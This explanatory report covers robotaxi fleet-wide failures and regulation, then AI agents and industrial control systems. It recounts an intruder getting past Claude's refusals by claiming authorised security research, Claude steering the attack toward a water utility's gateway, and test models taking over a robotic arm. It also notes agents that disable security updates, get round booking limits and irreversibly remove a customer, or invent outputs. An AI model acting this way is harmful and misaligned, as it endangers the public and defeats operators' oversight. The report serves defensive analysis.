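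A company can reduce this risk by releasing software in stages, though the early stages can miss faults that are rare or that matter only in certain conditions. Suppose a new version has a fault that appears on average once in 100,000 hours of driving, and a fleet of 4,000 cars each drives ten hours a day. Across the whole fleet, the fault would appear about every two and a half days. If the company first installs the version on 40 cars, only those cars are at risk, but the fault would take an average of 250 days to appear. Few companies would wait that long. And if the fault only matters in a flood, a trial during a dry month won't reveal it, however many cars take part.

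Repairs go out through the same channel. Waymo could keep its whole fleet off flood-prone roads on the day of the accident, whereas its new construction-zone software took almost two weeks to reach every car. The difference makes sense, because closing a road to the fleet is a simple change that is unlikely to create a new driving fault. New driving software can create one, and sending it to every car at once would spread any mistake across the whole fleet.

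### China's freeze on new licences

After the Wuhan outage, China reportedly stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles. *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, an April Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said three government agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis or pilot projects and told local governments to review their safety arrangements and improve monitoring. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and two other ministries didn't answer requests for comment.

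The freeze stopped companies from adding robotaxis, starting new test projects and expanding to new cities, but it did not take existing cars off the road. Baidu's service in Wuhan was suspended separately, while its competitors Pony AI and WeRide said their services were running normally. If either competitor's fleet had a shared fault like Baidu's, cars with that fault remained on the road during the review.

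A freeze limits how large the next failure can be, since a fault that stops every car stops more cars in a larger fleet. It also gives regulators time to investigate. But it holds back a company with a well-designed system as much as the one whose cars failed. China had already frozen approvals for several months in late 2024 to calm public anger in Wuhan, where residents feared that robotaxis would put taxi drivers out of work.

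The industry-wide review finished in late June, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). The article, a Bloomberg report, also relies on unnamed sources, and the ministry again didn't comment. But public evidence supports part of it. Momenta, a Chinese driving-software company, announced it had received a licence for trials in Shenzhen. Wuhan residents also posted videos of Apollo Go cars back on the streets from early July, some with safety drivers inside.

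What the review achieved is unclear. The cause of the outage was not disclosed, so outsiders couldn't check whether other companies had the same weakness. Meanwhile, Shenzhen had lowered its barriers to entry and was considering opening the whole city to robotaxis.

### China's mandatory standard

On 4 August 2026, China announced its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles with level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, or level 4 systems, which don't. It excludes automated parking. According to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026), the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, 15 months after the Wuhan outage.

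Manufacturers will have to manage safety from design through operation on the road. China Daily's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must be tested in simulation, on a closed course and on public roads before deployment. A level 3 car must also monitor whether its driver is ready to take over, and manufacturers must explain to users what the system can't do.

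According to CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the standard also requires an override that deactivates the system. In a level 3 car, this lets the driver take back control. It is less clearly useful in a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat, where switching off the driving software may just leave the car where it is. An override could still help a police officer move the car, if the car has controls the officer can use.

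The duty most relevant to Wuhan is the June draft's requirement that cars handle a lost connection on their own. If the final standard keeps it, a server failure should no longer leave cars without a fallback. But the draft allowed that fallback to be a safe stop, so 100 cars could still stop on the same evening, each in a place that would be acceptable for one car.

Neither China Daily nor CNA mentions any duty concerning many cars that fail at once. A driving system can pass the tests they describe one car at a time. To test for a fleet-wide failure, a manufacturer could simulate a city, cut the connection to every car and count the blocked lanes. It could run such a test as part of its duty to manage risk throughout a vehicle's life, but it might still comply without one.

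### California's limits on roads, areas and fleet size

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers commercial services, ties each permit to operating limits. A company needs approval before it enters a new area, uses a new type of road, changes its operating hours, or raises its top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. In November 2025, for example, the DMV allowed Waymo to operate throughout the Bay Area and in nearly all of Southern California, as CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports.

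Fleet size is not on the list of changes that need approval. A company could go from 1,000 cars to 5,000 in the same area without amending its permit, even though a single fault could then stop five times as many cars. The DMV can reduce a company's daily fleet in an area, but only as an enforcement measure after it has identified a problem. It can also restrict road types, weather and hours, or require a safety driver.

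The November freeway ban was the first prominent use of these powers. The DMV normally must give 30 days' notice, but it can act at once when it finds an "imminent hazard". It banned driverless Waymo cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November, six days after the Burlingame incident. The department said the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, despite an earlier restriction and the repairs that followed the May incidents.

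Waymo then stopped offering freeway rides in every other market too, although the order applied only in California. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) lists the affected markets outside the state as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo's cars could still use city streets in every market. To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show the DMV that its repairs work. It may also request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the ban continues in the meantime.

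This measure was stronger than the June recall because it left the decision to resume with the regulator. In June, Waymo itself decided when its cars were ready for freeways, and in the autumn they again drove into closed lanes.

The rules also let the DMV immediately suspend vehicles with an open federal recall of their driving system. If a company's vehicles share software, that can mean its whole fleet. The November recall over closed lanes covered all of Waymo's vehicles and had only an interim remedy, so the DMV could probably have suspended every Waymo car in California, on city streets as well as freeways. The power is discretionary, and using it automatically would be a mistake, because a company that expects to lose its whole service when it reports a defect has a strong reason to report late.

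A company can lose its permits. Cruise, once Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco, lost both its commercial permit and its driverless testing permit, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Testing before deployment gives only limited protection against rare faults. A company testing ordinary cars must complete at least 50,000 miles at each stage, but even if no accident happens over that distance, the true rate could be as high as about one in 17,000 miles. The rules therefore also require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicles, their software and the company's operations are safe enough.

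Once the cars are in service, companies must report every quarter on each time one of their cars became immobilised. Fleet operators must include the date, time and place, but manufacturers of privately owned cars may leave these out. These details matter more than the total because they show whether a hundred breakdowns were spread over three months or all happened on one evening, which would suggest a shared cause.

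### Ordering a fleet out of an emergency area

Since 1 July 2026, California officials have also been able to send all of a company's cars away from an emergency. The official sends an "emergency geofencing message" identifying the area to leave or avoid, which can be just a street address or an intersection. FindLaw's copy of the statute lists dispatchers, police officers and first responders among the people who may send one. The company must issue the order to its fleet within two minutes, and the restriction lasts as long as the official specifies.

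The two-minute deadline applies to sending cars the order, not to clearing the area. During the San Francisco blackout, the city told robotaxi companies at 5:32 p.m. to avoid the area around a fire near Grant Avenue, and 11 minutes later a Waymo car was blocking the street. Under the new rule, Waymo would have had to send the order by 5:34. A car at 15 miles an hour covers about 400 metres a minute, so cars in free-flowing traffic could have left in time. But a car already stuck at a dark intersection, waiting for remote assistance, would have stayed there even after receiving the order.

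The order also depends on a working connection. If a fleet loses contact with its operator, as may have happened in Wuhan, nobody can direct it out of an area. California requires operators to monitor their cars through a redundant communications network and to describe what a car does when the connection fails. The rules don't limit how many cars may fail together.

Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds whenever their cars are on the road. The person who answers must know the car's situation and be able to stop it, move it as directed, or let someone at the scene move it.

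Meeting the 30-second limit during the December blackout would not have taken many people. The dispatchers' 31 calls took two hours and 36 minutes, including time on hold, over a period of about five hours, so answering them would have taken about half of one person's time on average. Two or three people with no other duties could have answered almost every call promptly, unless many came at once. But the rule doesn't explicitly require separate staff. If the same people also handle requests from the cars, a blackout can overload both services again.

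The rules came just before the Fourth of July stranding, but officials may not have been able to use them yet. A company has 30 business days to give an official the information needed to send these messages, so a city that asked on 1 July might have had to wait until mid-August. Cars also can't follow a message to leave when closed roads and crowds block the way out.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that the DMV may limit or suspend a company's permit if its cars violate an emergency restriction. On the same date, police gained the power to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. These notices give the regulator evidence that doesn't depend on a company detecting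 its own mistakes.

### The case that driverless cars crash less

Waymo's main reply to its critics is that its cars are safer than human drivers. Potter reports that the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries over the miles its cars have driven without a person at the wheel. If these figures are right, restrictions that shift rides to human drivers would lead to more injury crashes. For example, if human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's cars would have 0.72, so each million miles shifted to human drivers would add about three.

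However, the 82% figure doesn't show whether the freeway ban has this drawback, because it is an average over all of Waymo's driverless miles. The company opened California's freeways to its robotaxis only in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). A robotaxi can be much safer than a human driver in city traffic but worse at recognising a closed freeway lane.

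These are also the company's own figures. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analysed federal data instead and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. It also reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road. Both can be true if the cars' mileage grew faster than their accidents did. A falling rate shows that Waymo is improving, but it doesn't confirm the 95% or the 82%, because it doesn't compare Waymo with human drivers.

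Such a comparison divides each group's crashes by its miles, so the result depends on which crashes and miles are counted. People often don't report minor bumps, while a robotaxi company records nearly everything, so human drivers look safer than they are. The choice of miles can favour the robotaxis. A company that pulls its cars off the road in a flood avoids the most dangerous hours of the year, so a fair comparison would leave those hours out of the human figures too. Serious crashes are easier to compare because few go unreported, but they are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. If human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over some distance and the robotaxis had one, the reduction is 95%, but because of chance the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 72%, which would still be a large improvement, to more than 99%.

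It is plausible that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but the size of the difference is less certain. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, told CBS News in 2025 that driverless cars should meet a higher standard than human drivers.

A company's crash record also includes miles driven with software it no longer uses. Suppose each of 4,000 cars drives 150 miles a day, and human drivers have 0.2 serious crashes per million miles. In its first week, a new version covers 4.2 million miles. At the human rate, it would have 0.84 serious crashes on average and a 43% chance of having none. A first week without a serious crash is therefore weak evidence that an update is safe, even if the fleet's earlier record was good.

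Fleet-wide failures are a bigger problem for this argument, because a fleet's average death rate can look excellent for years before the first one. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles and a driverless fleet causes 90% fewer. If the fleet drives 200 million miles a year, it prevents 1.8 deaths a year. Now suppose that about once in 50 years a shared fault stops the whole fleet during a disaster, and 50 people die because fire engines and ambulances can't get through. That averages one death a year and cuts the net benefit to 0.8 deaths prevented a year. If each such failure killed more than 90 people, the fleet would do more harm than good on average. Yet the fleet would have an 82% chance of going ten years without one.

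These numbers are invented, and nobody has linked a death to the outages in Wuhan or San Francisco. If real fleet-wide failures stay that mild, the lives saved in ordinary traffic matter far more. An operator may also be able to reduce the risk without losing that benefit, for example by dividing its fleet among separate servers. But regulators can't use the crash rate to judge whether the operator has reduced the risk. The rate might not change even after a disaster, because a stopped car that blocks an ambulance doesn't count as a crash.

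## How close software agents have come to industrial controls

Unlike robotaxi software, agents based on general-purpose language models can reach machinery through the computer networks of water utilities, power stations and factories. Those networks connect to operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. The best-documented attempt to reach operational technology with language models, in Mexico in January 2026, failed.

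### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified intruder attacked nine Mexican government bodies with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Gambit Security, which uncovered the campaign, asked the industrial security company Dragos to examine the intrusion at the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts that the models wrote.

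The intruder got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server with an industrial gateway. This software passes data between plant equipment and office computers and lets staff monitor and control the equipment. The intruder hadn't asked Claude to look for industrial systems and showed no real knowledge of them. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, Claude rated the gateway high-value because of its link to critical infrastructure and recommended it as a priority target. Two rounds of automated login attempts failed, and the intruder went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems.

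Dragos describes Claude as working by prompt and response. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) counts 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands across the whole Mexican campaign, or about five commands per prompt. A person therefore kept directing Claude, though it did a good deal of work between instructions. Accounts differ on who initiated the login attempts. SecurityWeek reports that Claude recommended them, while Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) says that the intruder instructed Claude to attack the gateway. Both could be right if Claude recommended the attempts and the intruder then told it to proceed.

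In May, Dragos said that it was not currently seeing attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and that the models had contributed no new industrial techniques. But Claude built tools in hours that would normally take days or weeks, and it identified the gateway for an attacker who might have overlooked it.

Dragos sells network monitoring for industrial sites, so its advice that plants need monitoring as well as firewalls and passwords also promotes its products. Its finding that the models did nothing new is easier to trust, because a more alarming account would probably have helped sales more. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, reaches similar conclusions in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) but relies on Dragos. SC Media reports that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute deny that the intruder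 breached them, but those denials concern other parts of the campaign.

### What limited the harm in Monterrey

The models' refusals did not stop the campaign. SC Media reports that Claude flagged some requests but that the intruder got past its objections by claiming to do authorised security research. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*) that the intruder used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the breached systems. It said that such work can also be legitimate and that it has banned the accounts. As with "close the outlet", a filter has difficulty here because a request to summarise network records can have the same wording whoever sends it.

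A single password protected the utility's gateway, and it most likely stopped the intruder, whose login attempts failed. The separation between the office and plant networks had already partly failed, because the intruder could reach the gateway's login page from the office side. There may have been further barriers behind the gateway, but the intruder didn't get far enough to test them.

The case also doesn't show whether the intruder would have known what to do after logging in. Other attacks suggest that such knowledge matters. Help Net Security describes an intruder who destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system at an Israeli food producer, an attack that required an understanding of refrigeration as well as access. By contrast, malware aimed at Israeli water plants deleted itself because of a coding error, and its developers had never finished the part meant to cause damage.

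A model might supply some of the missing engineering knowledge. Frenos, a security company, asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, compared with 36.2% for the best model with openly available weights. But the models worked from information Frenos gave them, and some plans left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker didn't have. Frenos says the study did not show that a model can choose a target or carry out an attack without human direction.

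Motive may have mattered as much as skill. The Monterrey intruder was looking for data and could find it elsewhere, so the intruder lost little by giving up on the gateway. Someone who wanted to cut off the water would have had more reason to keep trying.

### Tests on simulated and real equipment

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated industrial network called Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete the attack on this network. The model got stuck on the simulation's ordinary computer systems, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it handles industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed to complete Cooling Tower, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest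 models in UK cyber evaluation*.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI also reports higher scores on a simulated office network, which is a different task.

AISI gave the model access to the network at the start. The simulation had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model lost nothing by setting off an alarm. These omissions can change the result considerably. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of success on each attempt and can make five. The chance that at least one succeeds is

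1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%.

If defenders also have a 50% chance of noticing each failed attempt and shutting the attacker out, the attacker's chance of success falls to 46%. Real defenders could also interrupt an attempt in progress, which would lower that chance further.

Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, tested AI models on real equipment. Its laboratory in Virginia is isolated from other networks and laid out like a factory, with working controllers, a motor and a robotic arm. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the firm used two leading models, which it did not name. The firm gave them the network's boundaries and general directions, but no technical documents. The models achieved all eight objectives. In the last test, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT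 attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), a model took control of the robotic arm and moved it.

A language-model agent has broken into industrial equipment and made it move, though in a laboratory and with a person's approval. Booz Allen required the models to stop and ask before any action with a physical effect, a rule an attacker would leave out. The result also doesn't measure how reliably the models succeed, because achieving every objective once is easier than achieving it every time.

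Firewalls, separated network zones and security software slowed the models or blocked particular actions. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in another run a local-control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. But the models often found another route. One gateway was already connected to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified, so a single break-in could affect all of them. The same access would have let an attacker show operators false readings, as the stuck gauge did at Buncefield.

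In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. This complicates Dragos's advice to invest in detection, because an alert is useful only if somebody can act on it in time. An automatic safeguard like the tank's level switch doesn't depend on an alert, but an intruder may be able to reach it too. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, lists safety controllers among the controller models that attackers are targeting.

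Lack of skill prevents attackers from doing some kinds of harm, but it makes accidental damage more likely. Researchers at Forescout, another security company, used Claude to adapt an attack on one model of industrial controller to a similar one. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Claude needed their help to decide what to attack and how. Forescout says the final stage took more than eight hours and cost about $536. When the researchers and Claude then tried to extend the attack, they left the controller unusable. In a working plant, the same mistake would have left machinery without its controller, even if the attacker only wanted to look around.

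### The search for confirmed physical damage

If a language-model agent had damaged a plant, industrial security companies, governments or the trade press would probably have reported it. Dragos's account of Monterrey contains no such case. Neither does Help Net Security's summary of a Kaspersky review, which covers about 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. The joint advisory, published in August, describes attackers who use AI-written scripts against industrial controllers. The agencies think these attackers are studying their targets and preparing for later disruption, but they report no damage. Such a script is also not an agent if it only follows fixed steps after a person starts it.

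Attacks caused physical damage and disruption in 2026. On 13 October, Help Net Security reported that over the previous six months attackers had caused pressure loss and flooding at water utilities in at least seven US states and had shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Cybersecurity Dive reported that suspected Iran-linked hackers targeted water utilities in 12 states, and that some operators had to suspend service briefly or deal with sewage floods. The two counts may differ because not every targeted utility suffered a physical effect. Help Net Security says nobody has publicly attributed any of the incidents it lists to AI. None of these sources covers November or December 2026, so a later case is possible.

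The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened, partly because many plants keep poor records. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* cites Dragos's estimate that fewer than 10% of operational technology networks have monitoring. In 30% of the incidents Dragos investigated in 2025, the only initial sign was that somebody suspected something was wrong. Usually, nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack.

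Even good records from a plant may not show whether a person or a model chose the commands. In the Mexican case, researchers could establish the models' role because they recovered material from the attacker's servers. AI companies may also find misuse in their logs, but not if the attacker runs an open model on private computers.

TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites a count of 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025, by the security company Waterfall. Suppose agents had caused 3 of them, and each case had a 10% chance of being publicly linked to an agent. The chance of no public link at all would be

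0.9³ = 73%.

If agents had caused 30 of the 57, the chance that none would be publicly linked to them would be only 4%. The lack of public links is therefore better evidence against frequent damage by agents than against a few cases. But the 10% is a made-up figure, and if the true chance of a public link is much lower, even 30 cases could go unnoticed.

Most of these sources also look for attackers. If a company's own agent closed the wrong valve, a security firm would find no intruder, and the plant might record the event as an operating error.

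## Guidance for AI agents in water, power and manufacturing plants

A plant that connects its own AI agent to its machinery gives it access that the Monterrey intruder never got. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Australia's cyber centre and seven partner agencies published advice for plants considering this, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The advice is voluntary and covers predictive models, language models and agents. BP contributed to it, as did several sellers of network and security products, including Cisco and Palo Alto Networks.

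### The levels of a plant network

The agencies describe where AI fits in a plant by using the Purdue Model, a common scheme that sorts equipment and networks into numbered levels, with the machinery at the bottom:

| Level | What it contains | AI uses that the agencies describe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | None directly, but the readings can train models |
| 1 | Controllers that run one process | Small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
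| 2 | Operators' screens and supervisory software for one process or line | Predictive models that warn of equipment faults |
| 3 | Systems for the whole site, such as the archive of past readings | Predictions of when equipment needs maintenance, and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business systems | Language models and agents that improve workflows, and analysis of plant data |

A predictive model turns measurements into a number or a category, such as the chance that a pump will fail within 30 days. Engineers can compare its predictions with what the pump then does. A language model writes free text and may answer the same question differently each time, because its developers usually build in some randomness. This difference may explain why predictive models typically work on levels 0 to 3 and language models on levels 4 and 5, often with data exported from the plant. The agencies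 describe this division as typical practice and don't forbid plants from using agents on the lower levels.

### Limits in the December guidance

The agencies' strictest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. One reason is that a model can invent a plausible but false reading that an operator may act on. For example, a language model could summarise last month's alarms at the tank, but it shouldn't decide whether to shut the inlet at 5,700 litres.

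CISA and its partners also advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person who can approve, correct or stop what the system does. They don't ask for a person to approve every action. If a system only makes recommendations, the plant can put these through its existing procedure for approving changes. If a system rewrites control logic, the agencies suggest triggers that bring in a person, such as a safety threshold or a second sensor's reading.

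The agencies prefer that plants push data out of the plant network rather than give an AI system standing access to it. The model then works on copies of the readings. If the link is strictly one-way, even a hijacked agent in the business network can't send a command to a controller. But it can still give bad advice, and the agencies warn that attackers could use a central store of plant data to plan more targeted damage. A one-way link also rules out control from outside, so a plant that wants an agent to adjust valves has to run it inside the plant network or open a connection of the kind the agencies advise against.

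Plants should also set thresholds for reverting to conventional automation. For example, if an agent adjusts the flow into a tank using its own forecast of the level, the plant could return control to a conventional controller whenever the forecast is off by more than 5% three times in a row. That controller needs its own working sensor, or it may act on the same bad data as the agent. A person should decide when the agent resumes, because a system that resumes by itself could surprise people nearby, as the restarting haul trucks did. Manual control is a weaker fallback, since operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the skill to run the plant without it.

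One of the agencies' smaller recommendations is that plants log AI decisions under an identity distinct from those of staff and ordinary machines. If an agent then closed the wrong valve, investigators could at least tell from the plant's records that the command came from the agent.

### Safety instrumented systems

A safety instrumented system is a set of sensors, logic and valves or switches that brings a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. It is separate from the ordinary controller, which regulates production. For the tank, it would have its own level sensor, logic solver and inlet shut-off valve. If it shared the ordinary controller's valve and that valve jammed open, neither system could stop the inflow.

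When protection layers are independent, engineers can multiply their chances of failure. Suppose an agent in an invented plant makes one dangerous error a year. An alarm then alerts an operator, whose response fails 1 time in 10. When it does, an automatic shutdown acts, which fails 1 time in 100. The plant averages

1 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000 accidents a year,

or one accident in 1,000 years.

If the agent can also alter the alarm limits, whatever causes its dangerous error may also have switched off the warning. The alarm then no longer counts as an independent layer:

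| What the agent can change | Layers that still count | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Production settings only | Alarm and shutdown | 1,000 years |
| Alarm limits as well | Shutdown | 100 years |
| Alarm limits and shutdown settings | None | 1 year |

The 100-year figure is a cautious estimate. If only one in ten dangerous errors came with a disabled alarm, the average would be about 526 years. But nobody knows that share before the plant starts using the agent, and an attacker who took over the agent could disable the alarm every time.

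Layers can also lose their independence through ordinary design. If the alarm and the shutdown depend on one sensor, and that sensor is stuck 1 time in 100, the plant has an accident about once in 91 years even though everything else works as before. At Buncefield, a stuck gauge kept the alarms that depended on it from sounding.

Engineers using this method only have to estimate how often the agent makes a dangerous error, not predict what it will do. Even a bad estimate can be tolerable. If the agent makes ten such errors a year instead of one, the plant with both layers still averages 100 years between accidents.

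In a fleet of 50 plants using the same agent, there would be one accident every 20 years on average if both layers work, and one every two years if the agent can alter the alarm limits. A faulty update could also cause the same dangerous error in all 50 plants on one day. The chance of at least one accident that day would be about 5% if both layers worked and 39% if only the shutdown did.

### The May 2026 guidance on agents

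Six national cyber agencies later published guidance specifically on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. It mainly covers language-model agents in office IT and refers readers to the December principles for governance in plants. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Taken literally, this advice would keep agents away from most plant controls.

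The agencies recommend giving each agent only the access its task requires and checking that access at every request. If a system checks only at start-up, an agent can keep using a permission that should have lapsed. For example, an agent allowed to close the tank's outlet during Monday's maintenance could still close it on Tuesday. The agencies also want to stop agents from changing their own permissions. These controls would not have prevented the overflow in the tank example, because the maintenance agent was allowed to close the outlet.

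Permissions also have to cover the settings an agent might use as a shortcut. The agencies describe an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. Similarly, an agent told to reduce the number of alarms in a control room could raise the alarm limits.

The agencies advise organisations to classify actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility, and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that got round an Australian gym's booking limits for its user. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. In a plant, whether an action is reversible can depend on how quickly someone notices it. Reopening the tank's outlet within the first 120 seconds fully corrects the mistake, but after that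 water spills and can't be recovered by reopening the outlet.

Organisations should also introduce agents in phases, gradually expanding their access and independence and reducing both after failures. Like the staged release of robotaxi software, a phased rollout can miss rare faults. An agent that makes one dangerous error a year on average has a 78% chance of making none in a three-month trial.

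The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate cascading failure with a group of agents that plan, retrieve information and carry out tasks. A small flaw makes the agents repeatedly replan and hand work to each other until the system runs short of computing resources. Some agents then invent outputs, which others accept as true. The same could happen in a plant if a forecasting agent invented a figure for water demand and a production agent opened an inlet to meet it.

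To contain such failures, the agencies recommend isolating agents from each other and controlling what passes between them. They also suggest requiring several agents to approve moderately risky actions, and a person as well when the stakes are high. The extra agents help only if they make different mistakes. Two reviewers that each miss 1 dangerous action in 10 will both miss only 1 in 100 if their misses are independent, but still 1 in 10 if they run the same model and miss the same actions.

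For analysing how agents, people and equipment interact, the agencies recommend STPA, the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook.

### Vendors' agents and write access

Some vendors already sell agents that can change how a plant runs. Industry USA's *Honeywell Launches Experion Cognition Platform* describes a control-room system that simulates the plant in real time and looks for small deviations across several measurements that precede an alarm. The system compares these deviations with past steady operation and the plant's written procedures, estimates how likely particular failures are, and gives the operator step-by-step instructions. In "advanced autonomous configurations", it also changes setpoints, the target values that controllers maintain, through the plant's control system.

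SME Channels' *Honeywell Unveils AI-Powered Experion Cognition* presents the system as an answer to the shortage of skilled staff as experienced operators retire. That is a reasonable argument for a plant that can't fill its shifts, but the same shortage makes manual control harder to rely on as a fallback.

Honeywell sets stricter limits on its agents for regulated quality work, which only give advice and leave decisions to qualified people, according to Control Global's *Honeywell’s AI tools ease the move from automation to autonomy*. Ford (2026), in the Honeywell article *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, expects operators to decide how much authority industrial AI gets. BizTech (2026) reports Ford's advice to test agents on simulators and digital twins (software models of a plant) before giving them authority over production. It adds that an agent might update a logbook by itself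 but need a person's authorisation to change a critical process.

An agent that acts early may prevent more accidents than it causes. Suppose a plant without an agent has two dangerous upsets a year and, with the alarm and shutdown from the earlier example, averages one accident in 500 years. An agent that prevents 80% of those upsets but causes one of its own each year leaves 1.4 upsets a year, which lowers the average to one accident in 714 years. But if the agent can also change the alarm limits, the alarm can't be counted as protection against the upset the agent causes. The average then rises to one accident in 96 years, about five times the rate without the agent. Before buying an agent, the plant's operators need to know which settings it can change as well as how many upsets it prevents.

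Vendors can enforce part of this separation in the controller. Rockwell Automation, another maker of industrial controllers, documents how outside software can exchange data with a controller through a protocol called OPC UA. Its *About OPC UA access to individual tags* states that safety tags, the named values used in safety programs, can only be read-only or inaccessible over this protocol. An agent that connects this way therefore can't write to them, whatever its instructions. The restriction doesn't protect an alarm limit stored in an ordinary tag, or stop someone from reprogramming the controller by another route.

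Other products let the plant's engineers decide what an agent can change. Inductive Automation, which makes the Ignition control software, has announced a module that lets AI agents use plant data and custom tools. The engineers define those tools, so whether an agent can change a setpoint depends on what they build and allow. The module was still in early access in 2026, when a user on the company's forum described in *MCP Module Early Access* trying to connect Claude Code to it. Default settings will also matter. A training video from Inductive University for an earlier version of Ignition explains that new tags accept writes unless someone makes them read-only, whereas the principle of least access would make them read-only by default.

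### Human approval in fast processes and alarm floods

A human in the loop can prevent an accident only if there is time to act. Suppose the tank has an alarm at 5,400 litres, which sounds 60 seconds after the outlet closes. The operator needs another 60 seconds to notice it, find the cause and order the inlet to close. By then the tank is full, and because the valve takes 60 seconds to close, another 300 litres flow in and spill. The automatic level switch acts 30 seconds after the alarm, early enough to prevent a spill. In the accident calculation, an alarm that always comes too late doesn't count as a layer of protection, even if the agent can't alter it.

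Asking for approval before an action avoids this problem if the process can wait, but a fast agent can propose changes faster than an operator can review them. An agent that proposes a change every ten seconds makes 360 requests an hour, while an operator who spends a minute on each can review 60. The plant then has to slow the agent to a sixth of its speed or let most changes through without a proper review. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that agents can outpace human monitoring. CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly controls equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice.

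AI can also add to operators' workload by raising false alarms, so the December guidance advises plants to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model monitors 1,000 pumps, of which 10 will fail within a month. It flags 9 of those 10, but also about 50 (5%) of the healthy ones. Only about 15% of its warnings are real, and operators who keep finding healthy pumps may start to ignore them.

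A serious fault can set off many alarms at once. If 50 arrive together and each takes a minute to handle, an alarm that needs an answer within two minutes must be among the first two. If operators handle the alarms in random order, the response fails 96% of the time instead of 10%. If a fifth of the agent's dangerous errors cause such a flood, the average time between accidents in the original example falls from 1,000 years to about 370. Sorting alarms by urgency helps, but operators still face the kind of queue that overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistants.

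Conventional controllers have adjusted valves without human approval for decades, but engineers can test a fixed control rule over its whole working range, and the rule gives the same output for the same input. Neither is true of a language model, so there is more reason to require a person's approval before it acts on equipment. Approval is most useful for decisions that can wait and are hard to undo, such as changing an alarm limit. Under the May guidance, designers and operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

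### AI in functional-safety standards

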